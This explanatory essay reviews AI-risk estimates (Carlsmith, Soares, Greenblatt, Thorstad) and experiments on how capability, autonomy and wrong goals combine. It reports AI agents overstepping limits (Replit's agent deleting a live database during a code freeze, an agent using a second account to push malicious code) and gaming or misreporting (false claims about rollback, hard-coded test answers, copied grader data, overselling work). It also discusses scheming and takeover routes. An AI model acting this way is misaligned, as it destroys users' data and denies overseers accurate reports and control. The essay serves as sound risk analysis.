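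Another commenter pointed out that unpredictable moves are the best strategy in many games, so a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors would look incoherent. A rare failure can also have a high error-incoherence even if it takes the same form every time it happens. Under the formula for coding tests, an agent that deletes a database in one run out of 30 has an error-incoherence of 97%, even if it always deletes the same database with the same command. Most accidents worth worrying about are rare, so the measure will tend to classify them as random.

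Comparing long and short attempts at the same question has another problem. For some questions, short plausible arguments may lead to only one answer, while long arguments lead to several. Short attempts would then agree with each other and long ones would not, whichever model was answering. The correlation between length and inconsistency would still be real, and might help predict how models fail on difficult work. But it would be caused by the questions, so we couldn't infer that letting an agent run for longer makes it less consistent.

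One of the paper's authors replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The author thought "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and listed two other kinds of coherence that the experiments did not cover: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run fit together. The researchers then changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and toned down their blog post, for example by replacing the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the narrower claim that it doesn't imply more coherent errors.

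They kept the main argument. On model size, one reply noted that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of the three settings they examined. But those two were the survey of opinions and the bowl experiment. The third, which used real language models, gave mixed results. A second reply, about the model with almost no bias, argued that if such a model did pursue a wrong goal, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time, which would be a much better position. The experiments support the first half of that claim better than the second.

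Differences between copies matter for some precautions. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups of up to 32, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same. They doubt averaging would work for agents, because many actions are irreversible. A developer could still ask several copies to approve a risky action before any copy takes it. That should catch a random mistake by one copy, but not a mistake or goal that all the copies share.

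### Wrong goals the tests could not find

The Hot Mess paper divides bias into two gaps, one between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the designers intended. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which all had clear right answers, and they acknowledge this as an important limit on their findings. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. If the training objective is wrong, however, the second gap will remain and may become the main source of error. Marklund and colleagues' theorem describes the extreme case, in which a perfectly capable agent optimises a misspecified objective. The Hot Mess researchers therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and misspecified goals.

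Goal misgeneralisation belongs to the first gap. It is reasonable to expect this gap to vanish in situations that resemble training, but misgeneralised goals show up in situations that don't. For example, the CoinRun agent and the small Qwen2.5 model that had learned to choose option A failed about as consistently as a system can once the coin moved or the options were shuffled. Exams and software problems with known answers are poor tests for such goals, because models have trained on a lot of similar material.

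David Johnston, who defended part of the paper in the comments on RobertM's post, thinks its results are some evidence against a common argument for AI risk. The argument is that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its goals will. Capable systems should then fail consistently, because they can still pursue their goals effectively, so erratic failures would count against the argument. Johnston calls this evidence extremely weak, which seems right. The models are also well over a year old, and an hour of work on a software problem is short compared with the tasks that agents now complete.

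Even if failures on long tasks were incoherent, that would be only limited reassurance, because a less coherent agent can still be more dangerous. Another commenter gave the example that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but a civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to the worm.

### A deleted database

An accident at the software company Replit shows how much damage an agent can do without any stable wrong goal. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to running commands without permission and said it had panicked when it saw empty query results.

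The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling it back, but he recovered the data himself, and Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes a rollback that includes "any database changes". The agent's account of its own motives therefore deserves little trust. We also can't tell from one run whether the error was bias or variance. To find out, we would have to put copies of the agent in the same situation many times and count how many deleted the database.

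Whether the failure was consistent or random, a misunderstanding and the access to act on it are enough to explain what happened. The agent only had to be able to write a working database command, and did not have to keep to a plan for hours. Replit's response fits this explanation. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching the code. The separation and the planning mode restrict what the agent can reach, and would work whatever caused the mistake.

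So the claim that an accident requires all three drivers is false for accidents in general. It might still hold for disasters that require a long series of deliberate steps, because an agent that keeps getting sidetracked would probably fail to complete them. A single deletion doesn't require such a series, and in this case the harm came from the same unreliability that would hinder a long harmful plan.

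Much stronger models have had similar accidents since. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only some of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes another loss to a technical error involving junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. These reports show that greater capability has not eliminated such accidents, but not whether they are becoming more or less common per run, because nobody knows how many runs ended safely. Antipov concludes that unlimited permissions lead to losses. If the agent had been unable to write to the live database, the data would have survived whether the command was careless or deliberate.

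## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Permanently taking control from humanity would be much harder for an AI than deleting a database, and would probably require high capability, sustained planning and a wrong goal together. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%. He got the figure by splitting the argument into six premises and multiplying their probabilities.

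### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

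| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
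| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how well humanity's future can go | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 1 involves capability because capability is part of the definition of an APS system. Capability matters again at premise 5, because only very capable systems could overpower everyone. The definition also includes planning, and Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 is that specialised systems might do most useful work without planning. Premises 3 and 4 count only power-seeking that results from a problem with the system's objectives, whether a misspecified reward or a misgeneralised goal.

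The estimate has no separate premise for autonomy. According to Carlsmith, whether a deployed system seeks power depends on how its capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact, and the circumstances include monitoring and physical constraints. Premise 3 therefore already covers all three drivers, and the estimate multiplies probabilities for the premises rather than for the individual drivers.

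Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40% because a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the system deceived its testers, which he thought was possible but a fairly specific behaviour. He doubted premise 4 because smaller failures would probably come first and prompt a response, and because developers have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

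### How firm the 5% is

Small changes to the probability of each premise have a large effect on the overall estimate. Adding ten percentage points to each one, with a cap of 100%, raises the estimate from 5% to 13%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and he asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

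In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. That doubling could come, for example, from raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% and leaving the rest unchanged, or from raising the first five premises to roughly 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%.

Premise 1 looks much more likely now than it did in 2021, since AI agents can already finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. Putting it at 95% raises the total to 7.5% if the other probabilities stay the same, but some of them would probably change too. Carlsmith was optimistic about premise 3 partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and researchers have less time if APS systems arrive early.

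### What the multiplication assumes

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise conditional on the earlier ones, then multiplies these probabilities together. This is the chain rule of probability, so his calculation doesn't support the claim that the effects of scaling, autonomy and goal misgeneralisation multiply.

It also doesn't show what happens to the total when one premise changes. Suppose better monitoring halves premise 4, from 65% to 32.5%. If the other premises stayed the same, the total would halve too, to 2.6%. But premise 5 would then apply only to the disasters that happened despite better monitoring, and those would probably involve the most capable systems. If premise 5 rose from 40% to 60% as a result, the total would be 3.9%. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki say that a measure that mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes makes the remaining ones harder to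 recover from on average, even though it lowers the overall risk.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects to estimates of this form in general and calls the mistake the **multiple-stage fallacy**. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

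Yudkowsky thinks such estimates usually go wrong in three ways. People use their original probability for a late stage, when they should consider what they would have learned from seeing all the earlier stages succeed. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding stages lowers the final probability almost automatically. At 80% per stage, six stages give 26%, twelve give 7% and twenty give 1%.

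The first error can be large. Suppose 10% of outsider candidates are strong campaigners with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and the rest are weak ones with a 40% chance. A candidate picked at random has a 45% chance of passing any one stage, and multiplying six of those chances together gives 0.8%. The true chance of passing all six is 5.7%, about seven times higher, because a candidate who passes several stages is probably a strong one. After four successes, the chance of passing the fifth stage is 77%. In AI forecasts, capability could have the same role as the candidate's strength, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt treats it as a common cause in his own estimate.

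The chain rule still holds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the fallacy's name doesn't make clear whether the error is splitting a claim into stages or making mistakes while doing so. Another recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament split claims up all the time. That seems a fair defence of the method, but splitting claims up does make those mistakes easy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which also multiplies conditional probabilities, concedes that small results are "nearly guaranteed" once someone accepts the structure.

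Carlsmith discussed these problems himself, warning that readers may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, that the number of premises may affect the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore called his 5% a lower bound and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He also pointed out the opposite danger, that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

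As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He also wrote versions about avoiding catastrophe, in case readers are reluctant to agree with alarming statements. These checks are weak, as he more or less admitted, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflected the format of multiplying premises together. Soares (2021) pointed out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. Six such premises multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures.

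The format can't explain most of the gap between Soares's 69% and Carlsmith's 5%, because both used the same six premises. Soares gave those premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. He gave the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes to 77%. Splitting the argument further therefore lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, which he took as a sign that he wasn't immune to the fallacy. He and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how hard alignment is (premise 3) and whether a very damaging failure would lead to total disempowerment (premise 5). Using Soares's figures for only those two premises raises Carlsmith's estimate to 27%.

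The six-premise format may still have lowered Carlsmith's overall estimate somewhat. In his replies to Soares, he said he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in disempowerment than he had assumed.

### When survival needs many things to go right

Soares set out his own model in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which he posted under the name So8res. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. In his model, ruin is the default and survival requires several things to go right:

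- The state of the world has to allow a careful organisation enough time to build and deploy a safe system, without rivals or governments ruining the attempt.
- Researchers have to solve alignment, which includes noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it.
- The organisation that builds the system has to tell real solutions from fake ones, heed warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

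This model is disjunctive because a failure in any one of these areas could be enough for disaster. Soares accepts that it is not purely disjunctive, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation.

Restating Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe as a 95% chance of avoiding it doesn't change the estimate. The 95% is made up of 35% from premise 1 being false, 13% from premise 2, 31% from premise 3 and 16% from the last three. The estimate does depend on whether one success is enough to avoid catastrophe.

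Suppose developers rely on three safeguards: training that produces the right goal, tests that catch a wrong one, and controls that contain the system after release. Each works with a probability of 50%. If any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, disaster requires all three to fail, which has a probability of 12.5%. If all three have to work, the probability of disaster is 87.5%. The answer also depends on whether the safeguards tend to fail together:

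| How the safeguards are related | Chance of disaster if one is enough | Chance of disaster if all are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Each works 80% of the time in a competent world and 20% in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely | 26% | 74% |
| All work or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

Correlation brings the two models closer together. Soares acknowledges that this prevents him from reaching 90% just by listing more problems. Anyone who solves one problem is probably good at solving the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He bases his pessimism instead on a low opinion of humanity's competence, citing the American government's early response to COVID-19.

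Carlsmith's model also contains steps that a single case can satisfy, although it looks like a pure conjunction. Premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, there would be a 64% chance of at least one release, almost exactly his figure for the premise, even though each developer could honestly describe its own system as 95% safe.

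The choice between the models depends on whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure. Carlsmith expects failures of increasing severity, which people could contain and learn from, and points out that nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. If he is right, later safeguards can make up for earlier mistakes. Soares doubts that there would be many warning failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage, because he thinks few systems would be capable of that much damage but not of killing everyone. He argues that usefulness can rise suddenly as reasoning improves, since someone who gets 90% of the way through designing a molecular machine does not have a machine that works 90% as well. Carlsmith replies that most technologies improve gradually, and gives the example of the first aeroplanes, which flew only a few hundred feet.

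Their dispute is therefore partly about whether risk rises steeply once AI reaches a certain level of capability. If it does, developers may have to get everything right the first time, whereas if risk rises gradually, the safeguards are more like backups for one another. Recent accidents with AI agents show that small failures do come first, but not whether there will be failures between a lost database and a global disaster in severity.

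A commenter called titotal found a gap in Soares's list, which assumes that a misaligned system would defeat humanity. If such a system had only a 50% chance of winning, a 90% chance of creating one would mean a 45% chance of ruin. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a program can play it millions of times, and neither is true of taking over the world.

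### Different routes need different conditions

Both models are simplifications, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes. A disaster could occur if two conditions hold together *or* if a third holds alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) work out a version of this for AI. They distinguish four routes to a catastrophe and list the factors that matter for each:

| Route | Factors |
|---|---|
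| An AI system pursues the wrong objectives | Capability, access, weak safeguards, autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment |
| People misuse a system | Capability, access, weak safeguards, harmful human purposes |
| An organisation fails | Capability, access, weak safeguards, organisational weaknesses |
| Competitors rush to deploy | Capability, access, weak safeguards, pressure to deploy |

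Access means the channels through which a system can affect the world, including people who act on its advice. Persistence is how long it keeps acting, for example through stored memory or scheduled tasks. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate people's responses and adapt to them.

Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy and misalignment only in the first route. A harmful user can get dangerous help from a system that answers one question at a time and does exactly what the user wants, but that would be misuse, not an accident. Even on the first route, they don't require every factor to be high, and they warn that a factor left out of a route may still be relevant there.

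Restricting what systems can access should help on all four routes, whereas limiting their autonomy mainly helps on the first. We can't simply add up the risks of the four routes, because the routes affect one another. Competition can weaken safeguards, and a badly run organisation can give a system more access than it needs.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe how people could lose control without any single catastrophe. They might hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until they can no longer realistically take them back. Carlsmith's estimate excludes this route unless the AI systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage along the way. How much risk this excludes is unknown because Sienicki and Sienicki assign no probabilities and do not specify how the factors on each route combine. Their analysis is more useful for checking whether an estimate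 has missed a route than for producing an alternative to Carlsmith's 5%.

### Whether capable systems would seek power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions Carlsmith's reliance on **instrumental convergence**, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find certain things useful, such as money, influence and staying switched on. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this shows agents will pursue it, and especially that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

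A wrong goal alone doesn't close this gap. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. Thorstad argues that the known cases of goal misgeneralisation fall far short of the required degree of misalignment and often involve very simple systems, such as an agent that collected keys when it should have opened chests. He expects such failures to become rarer as systems get more capable and train on more varied material. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

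His point about degree is strong. The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a model can understand what people want without acting on it. Similarly, the small Qwen2.5 model could solve a maths problem and still choose option A. Larger Qwen2.5 models did this less, as Thorstad would predict, but emergent misalignment mostly increased with model size.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument for power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They proved that keeping options open is the best policy for most possible reward functions. Here "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states. For example, suppose an agent can end up shut down or in any of five other states. If we assign six different values to these states at random, shutdown gets the highest value only one time in six.

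Thorstad replies that training does not assign values at random. Most ways of shuffling his own values would make him rob old ladies instead of helping them across the street, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The same counting argument would then imply that most agents prefer to count sheep forever. If a clever agent would see that all these states amount to being switched off, we can infer little from the number of states about what it will do.

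The objection affects premise 3 of Carlsmith's argument at least as much as premise 4. Thorstad treats each premise as a separate claim, but Carlsmith's premise 4 is conditional on power-seeking systems being much easier to build than safe ones. Most of the doubt about power-seeking therefore belongs in the 40% for premise 3. Lowering that to 10% would reduce the total to 1.3%. Carlsmith's argument may also require less power-seeking from each system than Thorstad supposes, because premise 5 concerns the combined effect of many systems. People could end up with almost no power even if each system sought only a limited amount.

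*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers an earlier round of these objections, from Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. It argues that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power by default, at least if they are good at choosing means to their ends. It also argues that developers could not be extremely confident, before first deploying a new kind of agent, that training had removed this tendency. The paper notes that Thorstad and Gallow mainly criticise arguments that agents will seek power, and don't claim to show that they won't.

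The reply makes a probability close to zero hard to defend, but it doesn't establish Carlsmith's 40% or 65%. It also mostly doesn't answer Thorstad's point that a tendency to seek some power is not a tendency to take all of it. Both sides could accept that untrained agents would tend to seek power and still disagree about how reliably training removes the tendency. The theorem and the objections to it can't settle that disagreement, because Turner and colleagues' model does not include training.

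## Greenblatt's estimate with capability as a common cause

Carlsmith estimated the chance of a takeover by a particular date. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, instead estimated how the risk grows as AI systems become more capable. In April 2025, in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, he described three routes by which capability makes misalignment more dangerous:

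- More capable systems are more likely to be seriously misaligned, meaning that they deceive their developers and work against them without anyone noticing or training it out. Greenblatt expects this partly because models will do more reasoning that people can't read, and partly because more of their ability will come from reinforcement learning on long tasks.
- People use more capable systems more and give them more access. When he wrote, people usually checked a model's output where mistakes would be costly. He expects companies to run powerful systems unsupervised and on a massive scale, because it will be so productive.
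- Harmful attempts are more likely to succeed. A more capable system could sabotage safety research more subtly, would have a better chance of escaping its developer's control, and could compete better with humans after escaping.

These routes correspond roughly to a wrong goal, autonomy and capability itself, but in Greenblatt's account capability drives all three.

A commenter on the forum copy of the post asked how being given access differs from gaining power. Greenblatt replied that people grant access intentionally, whereas an AI gains power in ways its makers don't want. The commenter objected that a clever manager who always cooperates can end up running a company if its chief executive is passive enough. A developer who watches only for seizures of power would miss this, because nobody seizes anything.

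### Guesses for three levels of capability

Greenblatt estimated the risk at each of three milestones. The last column gives the value that each of three equal factors would need for their product to match his estimate.

| What the AI systems can do | Greenblatt's guess | Each of three equal factors |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the pace of AI research | 0.25% | 0.14 |
| Speed up AI research tenfold | 5% | 0.37 |
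| Fully automate AI research | 25% | 0.63 |

The percentages cover lesser harms as well as AI takeover, so 0.25% means that the combined risks from such systems are about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. They are estimates of "basically unmitigated" risk, where a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons.

The risk rises 20-fold between the first two milestones. If the three routes multiply and contribute equally, each has to grow by a factor of the cube root of 20, or about 2.7. The fivefold rise to full automation requires each to grow by a factor of only 1.7. Moderate growth in each factor is therefore enough to raise the total steeply, and Greenblatt expects risk to rise rapidly because there are several reasons for it to rise. His guesses rise less steeply than they would if every factor grew in proportion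 to the speed of research, in which case going from triple to tenfold speed would multiply the risk by 37.

But Greenblatt gave no separate figures for the routes and didn't specify how they combine. The total could be the same if one route grew 20-fold while the others didn't change. The figures he did give are judgements, which he called very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems, so reproducing them with a product is no evidence that the drivers multiply.

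*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a guess for misalignment alone. It puts the chance of scheming, or pretending to be aligned while pursuing other aims, at about 15% in the first AI systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold. If this applied to Greenblatt's tenfold milestone, it would have to be multiplied by about one third, for access and success together, to reach 5%. That factor is plausible, but the milestones differ and both numbers are guesses.

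Greenblatt expected serious misalignment to become plausible (which he defined as a chance above 5%) well before the overall risk passed 3%. If the overall risk is the product of several factors, this is a modest claim, because with a 5% chance of misalignment the other factors would have to multiply to 60% for the total to reach 3%. A test for whether a model *could* be misaligned would therefore give warning while most of the danger was still to come. He was less confident that misalignment would become plausible first if models keep reasoning in ways people can read, since it might then become plausible only once capability and access were already very high.

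In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% or 40%. This estimate covers every scenario up to that date and doesn't assume that companies ignore the problem, so it isn't an update of the 25%.

### Why a common cause matters

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI turns out less capable, and the chances of serious misalignment, of enough access to do harm, and of a harmful attempt succeeding are 0.1 each. In the other, AI is more capable and they are 0.5 each. The risk is 0.1% in the first world and 12.5% in the second, which averages 6.3%. Each factor averages 0.3 across the two worlds, so someone who estimated the factors separately and multiplied them would get 2.7%, less than half of the true average.

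Conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's avoid this error in principle. In the example, they are 0.3, 0.433 and 0.485, which do multiply to 6.3%.

Within each world, the factors multiply. They are correlated only because we don't know which world we are in. So a common cause is a reason not to multiply the factors' averages, but it doesn't show that the drivers amplify one another.

It also affects which safeguards are worth having, since 99% of the risk in the example comes from the world with more capable AI. A safeguard that halved access only for less capable systems would lower average access from 0.3 to 0.275. Multiplying the averages would give an 8% fall in risk, but the actual fall would be 0.4%. A safeguard that halved access only for more capable systems would cut the risk almost in half.

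The factors may also affect one another directly. Another commenter on the post argued that the growing use of AI contributes to misalignment, because people can oversee weak systems fairly well in both training and use, and systematic mistakes in overseeing training produce misaligned systems. The common cause may also be something that comes before capability. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* starts from people's demand for AI that can do very hard research, such as curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such work in advance, so the system has to aim at an outcome, keep learning and get round unforeseen obstacles. The report argues that training can't specify such a system's goals precisely and that the system will be difficult to oversee. On this view, refusing to use AI for that kind of work would reduce several factors at once.

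The evidence that capability makes misalignment itself more likely is mixed. Emergent misalignment mostly increased with model size, but larger Qwen2.5 models were better at learning the intended task. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports more scheming from more capable models, but Apollo warns that the ability to scheme and the inclination to do so are hard to separate in its tests. The increase could therefore reflect Greenblatt's first route, his third or both. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether strategic considerations, such as a threat of replacement, explained more of the bad behaviour in more capable models, and found no clear trend.

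### When one factor falls as another rises

Dependence can also make the risk smaller than the product of the averages. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 0.5 in one world and 0.1 in the other, but developers notice and set the chance of access at 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If attempts succeed with a chance of 0.3 in both worlds, each factor still averages 0.3 and the averages multiply to 2.7%, but the true risk is 1.5%.

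Developers do react like this to failures they can see. For example, after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, the company separated development databases from live ones. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt similarly said that models become less useful if they cheat too often, so companies accept some trade-offs to reduce cheating. He thinks the rate of cheating may settle at a level low enough for wide use but high enough to cause serious incidents.

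Since early 2025, Greenblatt had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more extreme. His examples fit the prediction that the worst cases would become more extreme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expected test answers into its code. In a later security test, by his account, Claude Mythos tried to get malicious code into someone else's software project and, when the maintainer refused, opened a second account to vouch for the code. If incidents become half as common but three times as harmful, expected harm still rises by 50%.

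The rates of misaligned behaviour have not fallen steadily either. Greenblatt said GPT-5.6 Sol showed more of several kinds of misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.5, which he had not expected. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Anthropic's models had come to misbehave less in the company's audits, though not with every release. Greenblatt suspects the models usually detect that they are being tested, but he accepted that better scores are some evidence of improvement.

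Developers can only react to what they notice. Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work, playing down problems and stopping early, mostly on large, difficult or hard-to-check tasks. He gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the result. The evidence is mainly his own experience, and he warns that he pushes models harder than most users do.

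In Greenblatt's account, greater autonomy can offset a gain in capability. Opus 4.5 could keep 200,000 tokens in context and tended to declare a task finished as it approached that limit. Opus 4.6 could keep 1 million and did the same thing, less severely, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000. The newer model was better on a task of any given length, but a user who gave it correspondingly longer tasks would see the same problem again.

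*SpecBench* measured both effects. Its agents could see tests of each feature of a program but not the tests that combined the features, and it measured cheating as the gap between the two scores. Stronger models had smaller gaps. But for every tenfold increase in program size, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent clearly cheated by building a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly failed to make its features work together would also have a gap, so some of the improvement in stronger models may just be better programming.

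Better models might also stay within their permissions more reliably, but the evidence for this is weak. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents use more authority than a request requires, found that larger models in the same family did not consistently do better, and in one case did uniformly worse. In one of its tasks, failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6% across model families. Agents used only the authority they needed mainly when the request made the required level nearly explicit. So a developer shouldn't count on the next model to respect limits set only in its instructions.

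### The closest experiments

To find out how the drivers combine, researchers would have to vary capability, permitted autonomy and the training objective independently in one experiment. No published study appears to do this. Four come close:

| Study | Capability | Autonomy or access | Objective or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Varied | Not varied | Nine flawed training rewards |
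| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 existing models | Task length and file access | Two related models with different training |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 23 existing models | Instructions to act independently | Conflict written into the scenario |
| Ying and colleagues | Five existing models, not ranked by capability | Whether a forbidden action was possible | Pressure and missing limits, with the same task |

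Pan and colleagues had the best control over training. They varied network size, training time, how precisely an agent could act and how clearly it could observe its surroundings. In the traffic task, for instance, they rounded the agent's actions to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network the same size. But they didn't vary how much supervision the agents had.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026), the newest of the four, reports a full factorial experiment, though not on these three drivers. Ying, Wu and colleagues gave agents ordinary office and software jobs and varied whether the agents were under pressure to finish, whether they had lost the rules about what they were allowed to do, and whether a forbidden action was available. For example, an agent sorting a mailbox might be able to delete messages without having permission. There were 1,200 runs across the eight combinations, five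 models and six kinds of work.

When no forbidden action was available, agents never broke the rules. When one was available but the agent could still see the rules, Ying and colleagues found no substantial rate of violations. When one was available and the rules were missing, the rate reached 55%. The first result is true by definition, because the researchers counted only forbidden actions that the agent carried out. The results therefore support a conjunction less strongly than they appear to, and only the effect of losing the rules is informative. In ten other kinds of work, agents broke the rules in 62% of runs when they couldn't see them, and in none when the researchers restored them, although the forbidden action was still available.

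The rules went missing in a realistic way, since long runs outgrow the text a model can process at once and software then replaces the history with a summary. In a follow-up, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it included them. Longer runs could raise the risk even if the agent's goal is fine. However, the researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary summaries lose them. An agent that isn't given a rule also isn't misaligned in Greenblatt's sense.

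*Reward Hacking Benchmark* allows the most direct comparison of a sum with a product. DeepSeek-V3 and the related model R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, each tried standard and hard versions of the same tasks. The hard versions offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Share of attempts with cheating | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
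|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

R1-Zero would cheat on 17.2% of the hard tasks if the effects of training and difficulty added, 52% if they multiplied the odds of cheating, and 90% if they multiplied the rate. The measured rate was 22.3%, a little above the sum and far below either product.

The 0.6% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 2.6%. At the top of that range, the product would predict 21%, close to the measured rate, so this pair of models alone can't show whether the drivers multiply. But the same pattern appears across the 13 models. Those that cheated more on standard tasks generally had larger percentage-point increases on hard tasks but smaller proportional increases. Most increases were between 1.2 and 7 points, and the largest was 8.4, for R1-Zero. For this kind of cheating, the drivers' combined effect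 seems to be somewhat larger than adding their separate effects would predict, and much smaller than multiplying them would predict.

In the same benchmark, cheating depended heavily on what the models could access. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of the grader's own data and copied the answers in two steps, instead of the roughly eight the honest method took. With the folder removed, it did the task honestly. Restricting file access alone reduced cheating by 37%, and a full set of protections reduced it from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of successful work. Those last figures are averages over all models and tasks, so they don't show whether the protections helped more with R1-Zero than with V3.

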